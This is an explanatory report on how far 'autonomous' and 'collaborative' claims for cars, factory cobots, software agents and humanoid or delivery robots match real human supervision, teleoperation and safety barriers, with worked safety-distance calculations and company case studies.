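# Advertised autonomy and actual human involvement in deployed AI systems

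## What do "autonomous" and "collaborative" mean, and what would show a gap?

In ordinary speech, a machine is autonomous if it works without people and collaborative if it works alongside them. Companies use both words to sell robots, cars and software agents (programs in which an AI model works on a task by taking actions, such as opening web pages or running code). Many of these products depend on people in ways the words don't convey, because someone has to watch the machine, approve what it does, help it remotely or keep other people out of its way. Engineers and researchers have built scales to describe such arrangements, and readers can use them to check a company's claims.

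Around the start of 2020, Tesla was charging $7,000 for a driver-assistance option named "Full Self-Driving". The name suggested that the car would drive itself, but the motoring writer Alex Roy pointed out in *Alex Roy’s Glossary of BS in Mobility, Self-Driving and Autonomy (Winter 2019/2020)* that cars with the option still required human supervision under all conditions. Liza Dixon, a researcher on human–machine interaction, argued in a 2021 piece in Gizmodo that a name is deceptive if it needs a disclaimer to contradict it. The Next Web's *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in ‘self-driving’ cars* (2020) observed that little stopped Tesla from using such names, because they are brand names and not literal descriptions.

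### Who drives, who watches, who takes over

The usual scale for road vehicles is in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. Its six levels depend on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds to what happens there, and who takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its operating domain. The operating domain is the set of places and conditions in which the maker designed the system to work.

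| Level | Who drives | Who watches | Who takes over | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Person and system (the system handles either steering or speed) | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Limited |
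| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled driver could go |

The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to catch hazards it cannot recognise. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a lay guide to the SAE scale, says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". At Level 3 the person may look away but must take the wheel on request, or when something obvious breaks, such as the suspension. At Level 4 nobody has to respond. If the passenger is asleep when the motorway ends, the car brings itself to a safe stop.

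Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the description of Level 4 for decades, and they are easier to build than a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather. SAE International therefore wants the operating domain stated along with the level, and says it is incorrect to call a Level 4 vehicle confined to one city centre "fully automated". Roy's glossary wrongly equates "full automation" with Level 4 in an entry mocking Tesla's use of the word "full".

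SAE has abandoned the terms "autonomous" and "self-driving". In robotics, "autonomous" long meant that a system had the ability and authority to make its own decisions. The word then spread until it meant little more than "automated", and it now obscures whether a vehicle relies on outside help. Roy would keep "autonomous" as a binary term for vehicles that drive without human supervision, which gives buyers a simple test. But "notonomous", the companion term Roy coined, covers only supervision from the driver's seat, so it would not apply to a car that someone watches from an office.

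Manufacturers assign a feature's level based on what they intended it to do, not on measurements, and in SAE's view no complete set of tests could establish the level. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still holds the role of standby driver, and a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver on board is still Level 4. The level is therefore good evidence of a feature's design but poor evidence of what happens on the road. The definitions do include one firm rule that a feature is Level 3 if it sometimes relies on a remote person to take over on failure, regardless of how the manufacturer advertises it.

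*Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) objects that Level 2 gives the driver whatever tasks the system doesn't handle and assumes that together they form a job a person can do. SAE can fairly reply that it describes systems and imposes no requirements. But legislators and carmakers build on the description, and people can easily mistake a scale that assigns someone a task for evidence that the person can perform it.

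### Sharing space, time and task

Scales for factory robots instead measure how far a person and a machine work in the same space, at the same time and on the same task. A common version has four steps. In coexistence, the two are in the same environment but generally do not interact. In synchronised work, they use one workspace at different times. In cooperation, they use it at the same time but on separate tasks. In collaboration, they perform a single task together and each responds directly to the other. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, gives the example of jointly lifting and positioning a heavy object.

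Organisations define "cooperation" and "collaboration" differently. *Human-robot collaboration*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, defines "cooperation" as using the same space at different times, which is the synchronised step above. EU-OSHA's three-step scale uses the same word for pursuing a shared goal through independent tasks. *What Are Cobots?*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, has a different scale that runs from a fenced cell to "responsive collaboration", where the robot adapts to a person's movements in real time. One of its middle levels is "sequential collaboration", which means taking turns, so a supplier who describes turn-taking as collaboration can cite the trade body's own terms.

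The committee that revised the international safety standard for robot installations dropped the term "collaborative robot", which does not appear in BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition. Under the standard, only an application can be collaborative, meaning the robot together with its workpieces, its task program and the equipment around it. Rosanne Jessop of the safety company Pilz explained in Packaging News' *What's in a name?* that this is because the same robot can stand in a fenced cell or in an open space.

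However, the definition of a collaborative application that EU-OSHA gives requires only that the robot and operator be in the same safeguarded space during part of the robot's sequence. One accepted method is the monitored standstill, in which the robot halts when a person enters and resumes when the person leaves, so the two never move in that space at the same time. A safety engineer may correctly call this a collaborative application, but it is only synchronised work on the four-step scale.

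### The user's role

For software agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built five levels around what the user does. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. Their running example keeps the model, the tools and the request fixed (explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022) and varies only the role:

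- At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request.
- At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's plan, divides the work with it and can take over any part.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant, who comments and asks for changes but may have no means of taking over directly.
- At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent interrupts only when it is stuck, at a login screen for instance, or when a consequential action needs a signature.
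- At level 5 the user is an observer with an activity log and an off-switch.

The five levels measure autonomy separately from capability, so an agent can be just as capable at level 1 as at level 5. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a program whose only tool is a calculator can have high autonomy if it runs in the background without supervision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels in its scheme for rating the risks of companies' in-house agents. It traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation.

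Feng and colleagues define a user as any entity, human or AI, that makes the initial request, so their levels don't necessarily show whether a person is involved. An agent with an "approver" may have no person approving anything. The role names can also mean different things in other scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes one scale in which the AI is the consultant and another in which the user is.

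### Why the scales do not line up

A higher level on the driving and agent scales leaves people with less to do, while a higher step on the robot scale involves them more. A robot working alone behind a fence may run for hours without help and still not reach the first step. Overstating a system's autonomy therefore hides the people involved, while overstating collaboration suggests joint work where there is little.

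The scales also differ in what they describe, since driving and agent levels apply to a system's design and interaction depth applies to its use. Interaction depth is how closely people and a system share space, time and task, and how often each responds to the other. It can change from one shift to the next with the same machine. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes the roboticist Robin Murphy's rule that any deployed robot will fall short of its target autonomy and leave people without adequate means of coordinating with it. The paper rejects one-dimensional scales of autonomy because a designer can aim for high automation and high human control at once.

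Checking a claim therefore requires several facts, of which five seem to matter most. An invented warehouse robot, which its supplier advertises as "fully autonomous", will serve as an example. It carries shelves from storage to a station where a worker takes the goods off. The warehouse runs fifty of these robots, and each makes eight trips an hour.

| What to compare with the claim | The invented robot |
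|---|---|
| Operating domain | A flat, fenced floor with markers to steer by; every robot stops if someone opens the gate |
| Share of steps done by people | Three of the seven steps in filling an order: workers pick, scan and pack, while the robot fetches, lifts, carries and returns the shelf |
| Frequency of intervention | One trip in 40 ends with a stuck robot, which a remote worker frees in about three minutes |
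| Who monitors | One supervisor watches all fifty robots on a screen |
| Who is responsible on failure | The warehouse answers for objects left on the floor, the supplier for software faults |

Fifty robots make 400 trips an hour, so the remote worker deals with ten stuck robots an hour, which takes half of the worker's time. From the same log, the supplier could truthfully advertise that 97.5% of trips need no help. The share of steps done by people can vary too, depending on what counts as the task. People do almost none of the shelf-carrying but three-sevenths of the order-filling, so "fully autonomous" is nearly true of shelf-carrying but false of order-filling.

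This robot ranks differently on the three scales. It is near Level 4 by analogy with driving, provided that it stops safely by itself when stuck. Its domain is about as demanding as an airport shuttle's. The remote worker, who deals only with blockages, is an approver on the agent scale. The robot falls short of coexistence on the robot scale because of the fence. The packers and the call every six minutes are not reflected in any of these rankings.

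Responsibility needs its own row because the SAE levels do not determine who bears it; SAE calls them technical rather than legal. The party held responsible for a failure may not be the one who could have prevented it. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the law around Level 2 cars encourages people to blame drivers even for crashes that those drivers had little ability to prevent.

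Researchers have proposed two ways to measure a software agent's autonomy. Feng and colleagues would run an agent alone on a set of tasks, then add user involvement in stages until the agent passes a chosen success rate. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. The result is ambiguous, since an agent may need help because it is weak or because its developers made it wait for permission. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs the agent for possible impact and built-in oversight, without running the agent. That is cheaper and less risky, but Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how users and agents interact. Neither method counts interventions at a customer's site, which requires records from actual use.

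### Ability, permission and description

What a system can do, what people allow it to do and what its seller says it does can all differ. The old robotics sense of "autonomous" did not separate ability from authority, though a system can easily have one without the other. Suppose the supplier's tests have shown that the warehouse robot can steer around people, but the insurer insists on the fence. A visitor who took the fence as proof that the robot cannot cope with people would be wrong. SAE International similarly notes that a car's operating domain may be restricted for revenue or risk management reasons as well as technical ones. The opposite mistake is to assume that a system normally operates the way it did in a demonstration.

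A deployment overhang exists when AI models could handle more autonomy than people give them. When a system is described as more autonomous than it is, critics call this washing. One variety is agent washing, which means selling chatbots or ordinary automation as AI agents. An older term is autonowashing.

Dixon coined "autonowashing" in reply to one of Roy's tweets, according to the Autonocast episode *Liza Dixon on Autonowashing and More*. Wiktionary's *autonowashing* dates the first posting of her paper to 18 October 2019. The journal version, *Autonowashing* (2020), which takes greenwashing as its model, followed in May 2020. Her definition, reproduced in *Word*, O'Toole's 2021 post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, is giving a wrong idea, through misleading or unverified claims, of how much human supervision a partly autonomous product, service or technology needs. Dixon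 extends the term to fully autonomous systems whose sellers exaggerate what they can do reliably under all conditions, and to people who unknowingly repeat false information about a system. Including people who do so unknowingly is hard to reconcile with her description of autonowashing as disinformation, a word that usually implies intent.

Dixon uses two measures. The paper's abstract describes a gap between how sellers present automation and what the system can do, while the definition concerns the supervision a product requires. The two usually agree, but they differ when a system can do more than its users are allowed to let it do. If a car could drive itself but its driver was still required to pay attention, a firm that advertised it as needing no attention would misstate the driver's duty. Supervision is the more practical measure for an outsider, because manuals, contracts and staff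 rosters record who must watch and who must step in, whereas reliability under all conditions is very hard for an outsider to establish.

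## How closely do people and collaborative robots work together in factories?

A cobot, short for collaborative robot, is an industrial robot arm designed to be safe near people. Cobots are usually light and rounded, some have padding, and sensors in the base or joints limit speed and force if the arm touches someone. Suppliers present them as colleagues. In the editorial that opens Müller's *World Robotics 2025* (2025), which the robot maker FANUC sponsored, Marco Ghirardello, who runs FANUC's European business, describes cobots as designed to work safely alongside humans. He also suggests having them work by themselves on night and weekend shifts.

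*Collaborative Robots*, an infographic from the trade body IFR, lists operation without safety fences as a key feature and says that cobots need no additional safety infrastructure. The same page requires a risk assessment for each application, which may well find that a fence is needed. IFR's *Demystifying Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) acknowledges that a part with sharp edges needs some form of fencing even if the cobot carrying it stops on contact.

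The press photographs in IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) show some of the range of work cobots do. In one, a FANUC cobot helps assembly staff test control panels. In another, a "collaborative robot" from the Danish maker Universal Robots moves laboratory samples from a tray to an analyser, and the caption mentions no person.

### What the evidence on use amounts to

According to IFR's own infographic, most collaborative applications today are either coexistence or sequential collaboration. IFR uses "coexistence" to mean that the person and the robot have separate workspaces with no fence between them. In sequential collaboration, they take turns. They do not work on the same thing at the same time in either type.

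IFR cites no survey for this claim. The 2020 paper attributes a similar statement to what "IFR members find" but gives neither the number of sites nor the method. IFR's members include companies that sell cobots and would gain from reporting deeper collaboration, which makes their admission somewhat credible. It loosely supports "most" but doesn't support any particular percentage. EU-OSHA repeats the finding but takes it from IFR, so its article is not independent evidence.

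Newer figures are available for sales. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted about 11,000 new cobots in 2017 and 18,000 in 2019, when they made up 4.8% of industrial robots installed. In 2023 it counted 57,040, or 10.5% of installations. In September 2026, the IFR reported that factories had installed more than 600,000 industrial robots of all kinds in 2025 and were now operating five million.

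None of these numbers measures collaboration. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) compiles them from reports by national associations and robot suppliers, and suppliers may not know how buyers install the robots. The count can overstate or understate collaboration because some cobots work behind fences, while some traditional robots fitted with laser scanners share space with workers.

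Published research is consistent with what IFR's members say. *Collaborative Robotics* (Montini and Rocco, 2024), a study in the Journal of Intelligent and Robotic Systems, reviewed the applications described in the literature and surveyed practitioners about the challenges facing the field. The review found that only a limited number of the applications counted as true collaboration, and even fewer as "intelligent" collaboration. Researchers tend to publish what is new, so the literature probably contains more close collaboration than an average factory does. True collaboration is therefore unlikely to be common in factories, though a review of papers cannot show how rare it is.

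In the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, 10% of respondents in industry said their workplace used cobots. In another survey, EU-OSHA's OSH Pulse, cobots were associated with more intense work, less autonomy, more surveillance and more people working alone. These are correlations, and firms that buy cobots may differ from other firms in many ways.

### Keeping a protective distance

Safety rules are a large part of why close collaboration is rare. Detailed rules first appeared in *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), also known as ISO/TS 15066. In 2025, most of its requirements were moved into ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot installations. A person and a robot can move independently in the same space at the same time if the system either keeps a distance between them or makes contact tolerable.

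The first is speed and separation monitoring. A laser scanner, depth camera or radar tracks the person, and the control system works out how much room the robot would need to stop before the two could meet. If the person comes closer than that, the robot slows or halts. It resumes when the person moves away. The specification's formula for the protective distance, Sp, is:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

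Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| Sr | Distance the robot covers before it begins to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
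| Ss | Distance the robot covers while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Left out for now |
| Zd | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | Left out for now |
| Zr | Uncertainty in the robot's position | Left out for now |

The total is 0.89 m. The factor of one half in the third row assumes steady braking, so the robot's average speed while stopping is half its initial speed. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* uses the same simplification. An installer who assumed the robot moved at full speed until it stopped would get 1.04 m.

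At 0.89 m, the robot stops just as the person reaches it, so the remaining terms provide the margin. For sensors that use light beams, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives C as 8 × (d − 14), where d is the sensor's detection capability in millimetres, roughly the smallest object it reliably detects. If d is 30 mm, C is 128 mm and the total rises to about 1.02 m. Bricher and Müller's depth camera needed no separate C, but its error in locating body parts could reach about 15 cm at distances of up to 4 m. Adding that error as Zd gives a similar total of 1.04 m.

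Most people standing a metre from this robot could not reach the part it was holding, let alone help to fit it, so the robot must slow down or stop before they can work on the part together.

The person's walking accounts for 0.64 m of the basic 0.89 m, so a slow reaction adds a lot to the distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) gives a distance of 2.92 m for a robot moving at 2.5 m/s and a person walking at 1.6 m/s. In its figures, raising the person's speed by 0.9 m/s adds 0.9 m, which implies that reacting and stopping take a full second, compared with 0.4 seconds in the example above.

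Slowing the robot shortens the protective distance considerably, because a slower robot also stops sooner. If the robot in the example slows to 0.25 m/s, a quarter of its former speed, and brakes as hard as before, it stops in 0.075 seconds and travels less than a centimetre while braking. The protective distance before margins falls to about 0.38 m, even though the calculation has to assume that the person moves faster, at 2.0 m/s, once the gap is below half a metre. The person and the robot can then be quite near each other, but they still cannot touch.

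### Limiting power and force

Work in which people touch the moving robot, or might touch it by accident, needs the second method, power and force limiting. The installer allows contact but makes sure it does not injure anyone.

The installer first works out which parts of the body the robot could hit or trap. Each part has its own limits for force and pressure. The limits also differ between a brief knock, from which the body can recoil, and quasi-static contact, in which the robot squeezes a hand or arm against something. The installer then measures the force and pressure at various robot speeds and sets a maximum speed that keeps both within the limits. The robot stops when sensors on or in it detect contact, and it may back away to free the person.

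Bricher and Müller followed these steps for a KUKA arm that was to tighten screws on an engine block. They set it to stop when the external torque in any of its seven joints exceeded 20 newton metres. They had it press on a measuring device at five speeds, ten times each, in two kinds of movement. When the arm moved towards the operator, force determined the permissible speed. When it moved vertically and could squeeze a body part, pressure also mattered, because even a modest force can hurt when applied to a small area.

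Limiting an arm's force is only part of making a cobot safe. IFR's 2020 paper points out that a cobot holding a sharp tool is dangerous however slowly it moves. EU-OSHA adds that force limiting suits only specially designed robots without sharp edges. It also says that people must be able to predict the robot's movements, because the protective stop usually triggers only on contact.

The numerical limits are less settled than the method. ISO wrote in 2016 that it expected the values to change. In the 2025 standard, they appear in an informative annex, whereas the annex on separation distance is normative, meaning an installer must follow it to claim compliance.

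### What safety costs in output

Suppose the robot in the worked example makes one part every 20 seconds at full speed, moving the whole time, and a worker has to come close for five seconds in each cycle.

| Arrangement | Seconds per part | Parts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The worker stays outside the protective distance | 20 | 180 |
| The robot slows to a quarter of its speed while the worker is close | 23.75 | 152 |
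| The robot halts while the worker is close | 25 | 144 |
| The robot always moves at a quarter of its speed | 80 | 45 |

Bricher and Müller report that installers often use the last arrangement, limiting a robot to the lowest speed that is safe anywhere in its workspace. This requires no extra sensors. The actual penalty is usually smaller than in the table, because parts of a robot's cycle, such as driving screws or waiting for a machine, do not depend on how fast the arm moves.

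In Bricher and Müller's own trial, a robot put three screws into an engine block while a worker did other jobs on it. A camera system located the worker's body parts and let the robot run at up to 1.6 m/s until someone came too near, when it slowed to a speed at which contact would be tolerable. Cycles were up to 35% shorter than with the robot at a constant safe speed, and more than 15% shorter than with a commercial laser scanner. The trial involved only one worker and one task. It also had no fenced robot for comparison, so it shows how much time better sensing can save, but not how much time is lost overall by removing the fence. Bricher and Müller do not offer the system as certified safety equipment.

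In the closest phase of that trial, which Bricher and Müller call "collaboration", the worker and the robot were doing different tasks on the same engine block. On the four-step scale of robot interaction, this is cooperation, which is less close than collaboration.

People who aren't working with the robot can slow it too. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that the monitored zone often extends into factory walkways, and that existing sensors treat a passing automated cart as a person. They propose dropping Sh from the formula when the approaching object is a machine, which would cut the distance in their example by more than half. In their tests, a thermal camera with a narrow view could detect a person up to 4 m away, but one with a wide view could do so only up to about 2 m. A warm motor on a cart might also be mistaken for a person, which would be safe but would slow the robot unnecessarily.

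### Is taking turns the better design?

Suppliers can argue that factories usually have no reason to want anything closer than turn-taking, and they are largely right about the engineering. EU-OSHA advises employers to reduce interaction and shared space as far as the task reasonably allows, so a low place on the interaction scale may result from careful safety work. IFR expects traditional fenced robots to remain the better choice where speed and precision matter most.

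A robot that takes turns with a worker is worth paying for even though the two never move at the same time, because it reduces downtime. To enter a conventional fenced cell, a worker may first have to shut off the power and secure the cell, and IFR puts the cost of such downtime at up to thousands of dollars a minute. A robot that pauses while someone fits a part and then resumes avoids much of this.

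In IFR's example of responsive collaboration, the closest form on its scale, a gripper changes its angle to match the way a worker presents a part. Because such movements are not fully predictable, the user has to show that everything the robot might do is safe. In 2020 IFR thought examples were unlikely to appear soon in most manufacturing, which depends on precision and repeatability. In its later summary, *How robots work alongside humans*, IFR expects new sensors and AI to make real-time responses possible but gives no date.

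Some reasons to buy a cobot have nothing to do with collaboration. Cobots are easy to program and move, and they take up little floor space, which appeals to small firms without robot engineers. According to the later summary, many cobot setups do not require direct interaction. In practice, "collaborative" is often a trade name for a small, convenient robot.

These are better reasons for the design than for describing it as "side by side" work. A cobot that takes turns with staff may be an excellent purchase, but the phrase still gives them the wrong idea of their working day. A manager who believes it may also plan for people and cobots to work together at full speed, which the distance calculation rules out.

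The other reply comes from the standard itself, under which only an application can be collaborative. This is sound, since the arm's maker may never see the tool that a buyer fits to it. It also doesn't look like an evasion by the industry. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* identifies the convenor of the ISO working group as Roberta Nelson Shea, who is also global technical compliance officer at Universal Robots, a company that sells its arms as "cobots". But the reply also weakens the sellers' claims, because the label on an arm is then little guide to how people will work with it, and IFR's 10.5% is a share of arms with certain safety features.

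Even a monitored standstill can count as a collaborative application, so a buyer would learn more by asking whether the person and the robot ever move at the same time, how close they get, how fast the robot moves when they do, and how much of the cycle this takes up. The instruction handbook should already contain part of the answer, because according to EU-OSHA it must describe the type of collaborative operation. A regulator or trade body could learn far more about collaboration by examining a sample of handbooks and visiting some of the sites than by doing another count of robot arms sold.

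## How much do humanoid and delivery robots depend on remote operators and separate work areas?

Unlike factory robot arms, which are bolted in place, humanoid and delivery robots are sold on their ability to go where people go. Humanoid robots, which have two arms and usually two legs, can move around a warehouse or a home, and small wheeled delivery robots share pavements with the public. But remote operators still control or help many of these machines, and barriers keep some of them away from people.

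Few humanoids do useful work. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics firm LinkerBot, estimated in October 2026 that customers had installed about 20,000 worldwide in 2025 but that at most a few thousand were working. Most of the others were for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

### What a remote operator does

In teleoperation, a person directly controls the robot's movement from a distance. The operator of a humanoid typically wears a virtual-reality (VR) headset showing the robot's camera view. Sensors track the operator's head and hands, and software turns those movements into commands for the robot's joints. A delivery robot only needs steering and speed commands, so a game controller is enough.

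Companies use teleoperation to control robots in demonstrations, free stuck robots, and produce training data. For training, a computer records the camera images together with the operator's movements. Engineers then train a model to predict the movements from the images, so that it can later make similar movements by itself. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla has trained its humanoid, Optimus, with workers in motion-capture suits and VR headsets. Agility, which makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit, combines remotely operated demonstrations with simulation and conventional control, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

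A ten-second video of a humanoid putting a plate in a dishwasher under an operator's control would look the same whatever the operator's purpose, but the purpose changes what the video is evidence of. If the operator is performing for an audience, the video is evidence that the hand can hold a plate. If the operator is rescuing the robot, it is evidence that the software failed and that the company has staff who can finish the job. If the operator is producing training data, the robot may learn the task later, but the video cannot show whether it will.

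A robot filmed without a remote operator may still not be autonomous. *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a blog post that draws on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, distinguishes autonomous robots from pre-programmed ones, which follow a fixed set of instructions. A pre-programmed robot can dance well without responding to anything around it.

Makers often don't say whether the robot in a video is autonomous. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a little-known website, checked the labels on ten robot videos in October 2026. Three, all from the American company Figure, had labels stating that the robot was autonomous. One had a partial label, five had none, and the site could not check the last. Ten videos are too few to describe the industry, and a label shows only what the maker claims.

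### Four humanoids and the people around them

| Robot | Company's claim | Task | Number of robots | Human help | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Optimus, October 2024 | "Not walled off" | Serving drinks, talking to guests | Several | Remote operators | None |
| 1X's NEO | "Works autonomously by default" | Household chores | First customer deliveries only | Remote operators in VR headsets | None, but owners can put rooms off limits |
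| Figure 02 at BMW | Contributed to more than 30,000 cars | Loading sheet metal for welding | Not stated, perhaps one running at a time | Goal of zero interventions per shift, result not stated | Not stated |
| Agility's Digit | Works in human spaces | Moving plastic bins to conveyors | Three at its flagship customer | Staff on site can intervene | Yes |

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, introduced the Optimus robots at the company's robotaxi event in October 2024. PC Gamer reported that he told the audience Optimus was "not a canned video" and that the robots would walk among them and serve drinks. Robots served drinks at the party afterwards. The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) reported that people had been controlling them remotely. Musk's quoted statements could all be true of a remotely operated robot, but the investor Gene Munster wrote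 that he had been "fooled".

Tesla did not advertise the operators, but a guest heard one robot say, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous." Fortune, citing the Los Angeles Times, says Musk may have made a late request for the robots to join the event. That could explain why Tesla needed operators, but not why it left most guests to work out for themselves that the robots had them. Tesla had not responded to the reports when Entrepreneur covered them in *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’*.

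A year later, Musk wrote that a video of Optimus practising martial arts showed "AI, not tele-operated" movement. This time he addressed whether a person was controlling the robot, but his answer does not rule out a rehearsed routine. An Optimus fell over at another demonstration in December 2025. The fall alone is poor evidence about who was in control, because a robot can lose its balance with or without an operator.

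1X, which makes the home humanoid NEO, is more open about its operators. According to TBPN Digest (2025), 1X tells customers that NEO "works autonomously by default" and that owners can schedule a 1X expert to guide it through unfamiliar tasks. These experts are 1X employees in the United States. But when Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO in 2025, an operator controlled everything it did.

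Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* explains that in this "Expert Mode", an owner chooses the times and lists the harder chores, and an operator in a VR headset carries them out. Owners can keep the robot out of parts of the home. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, says that the robot cannot pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. A family has no fence around its robot, so limits like these have to provide some of the protection a fence would.

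1X tells critics that NEO will become autonomous through the work of its operators. McKay, in *1X Announces Home Trials for NEO Gamma Humanoid Robots*, described home trials that would rely heavily on teleoperation to gather data. 1X has since announced a model that it says is letting NEO start to learn on its own. The argument is reasonable, and buyers who read the terms know that a person may be looking through the robot's cameras. But the argument is a reason to expect autonomy later, while "by default" describes the robot on sale now.

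*Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid* (Crowe, 2025) described a major gap between what NEO could do and the autonomous robot that 1X had promised for 2026. Reports from 2026 suggest that the gap remained. Citing a Wired interview, *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) reported in July that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in a video of NEO's new hands. 1X has begun deliveries to consumers, according to Contrary Research's *1X*. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as working under an operator in a VR headset.

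1X has a strong financial reason to rely less on its operators. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体, reports that Agility estimates the full cost of a human worker at about $30.50 an hour. If a 1X operator costs the same, a month's subscription would cover about 16 hours of help, even if none of the money went toward the robot.

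Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment of its robots at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots put three sheet-metal parts at a time on a fixture, where fixed robot arms welded them. They had 84 seconds for each cycle and had to place the parts to within 5 millimetres. They loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about 30,000 sets of three, which works out to one fixture load per car.

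Figure does not state how many robots it used, but there was probably about one on the line at a time, even if others stood by. It reports more than 1,250 hours of running in ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. That is about 125 shifts, or roughly six months of weekdays, which matches the six months of daily running Figure also mentions. At 84 seconds each, 30,000 loads take 700 hours. The robot could have spent the other 550 hours waiting for the line, in tests or stopped by faults, and only the stoppages would count against it.

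Figure defined an intervention as a person having to pause or reset the robot, and set a goal of zero per shift. It says every intervention was logged, but does not report how many there were. Its target for correct placement was above 99%. A ten-hour shift has time for about 430 cycles, so a robot could come close to that target and still misplace parts about four times a shift, which someone would presumably have to correct.

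The company has since retired this model in favour of Figure 03. In early 2026 it showed a robot running newer software and washing dishes autonomously, and 钟 judged NEO to be clearly behind it.

Agility's Digit has the longest commercial record of the four. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, it lifts plastic bins from wheeled robots and puts them on conveyors. When the pilot began in late 2023, Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst said there was "no need to redesign the warehouse" or add infrastructure beyond what people already use, according to Robotics 24/7's *GXO begins pilot of Agility Robotics’ Digit robot*. But in *Built for the Real World*, published shortly before it unveiled its fifth model in September 2026, Agility Robotics acknowledged that every humanoid it had deployed worked behind physical barriers.

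By then Agility was promoting its new model as one that didn't need barriers. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, said that nobody could put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needed "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls", according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). He was right, and every Digit then at work had this limitation.

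Agility reports nine customer facilities and more than 65,000 hours of operation, but the scale at each site is small. Nexithon Technologies found that Agility's stock-market filing lists three robots at its flagship customer and revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026. At Agility's quoted rental of about $8,500 a month, that revenue would cover between three and four robots for six months. Digit took about 17 months to move its first 100,000 totes at Flowery Branch, which 钛媒体 calculates as 196 a day, less than a skilled worker moves in one shift. Its task accuracy was about 98%. If the other 2% all needed a person, staff would have to help with about four totes a day, a low number partly because the robot moves so few.

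### Why a walking robot is hard to stop

Agility replies that the barriers are a deliberate safety measure. It argues that companies whose robots bump into people in demonstrations have not made safety a priority. Agility benefits from that comparison, but the engineering problem behind it is real.

When something goes wrong with a fixed robot arm, the safety system can cut the power and the brakes hold the arm in place. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall onto the person the emergency stop was meant to protect.

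The new Digit 5 is about 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg. If it fell like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s, or 26 km/h. A real robot would probably buckle at the knees and land more slowly, but it would still be a heavy object falling from head height. If the fall took one second and a person was walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the person would have to be at least 3.4 m away when the fall began to avoid being hit. That distance is the robot's length of 1.8 m plus the 1.6 m the person would walk. The fixed arm in the earlier example needed about one metre.

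Agility Robotics' third-generation Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if the two lost contact. They moved the controller on board, where it can intervene when the main software fails. They also added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors stay powered after someone presses the button until the robot can come to rest without falling. However, this stop needs working motors and balance software, which may be what has failed. Agility judged that even these measures could not guarantee people's safety, so it kept the barriers.

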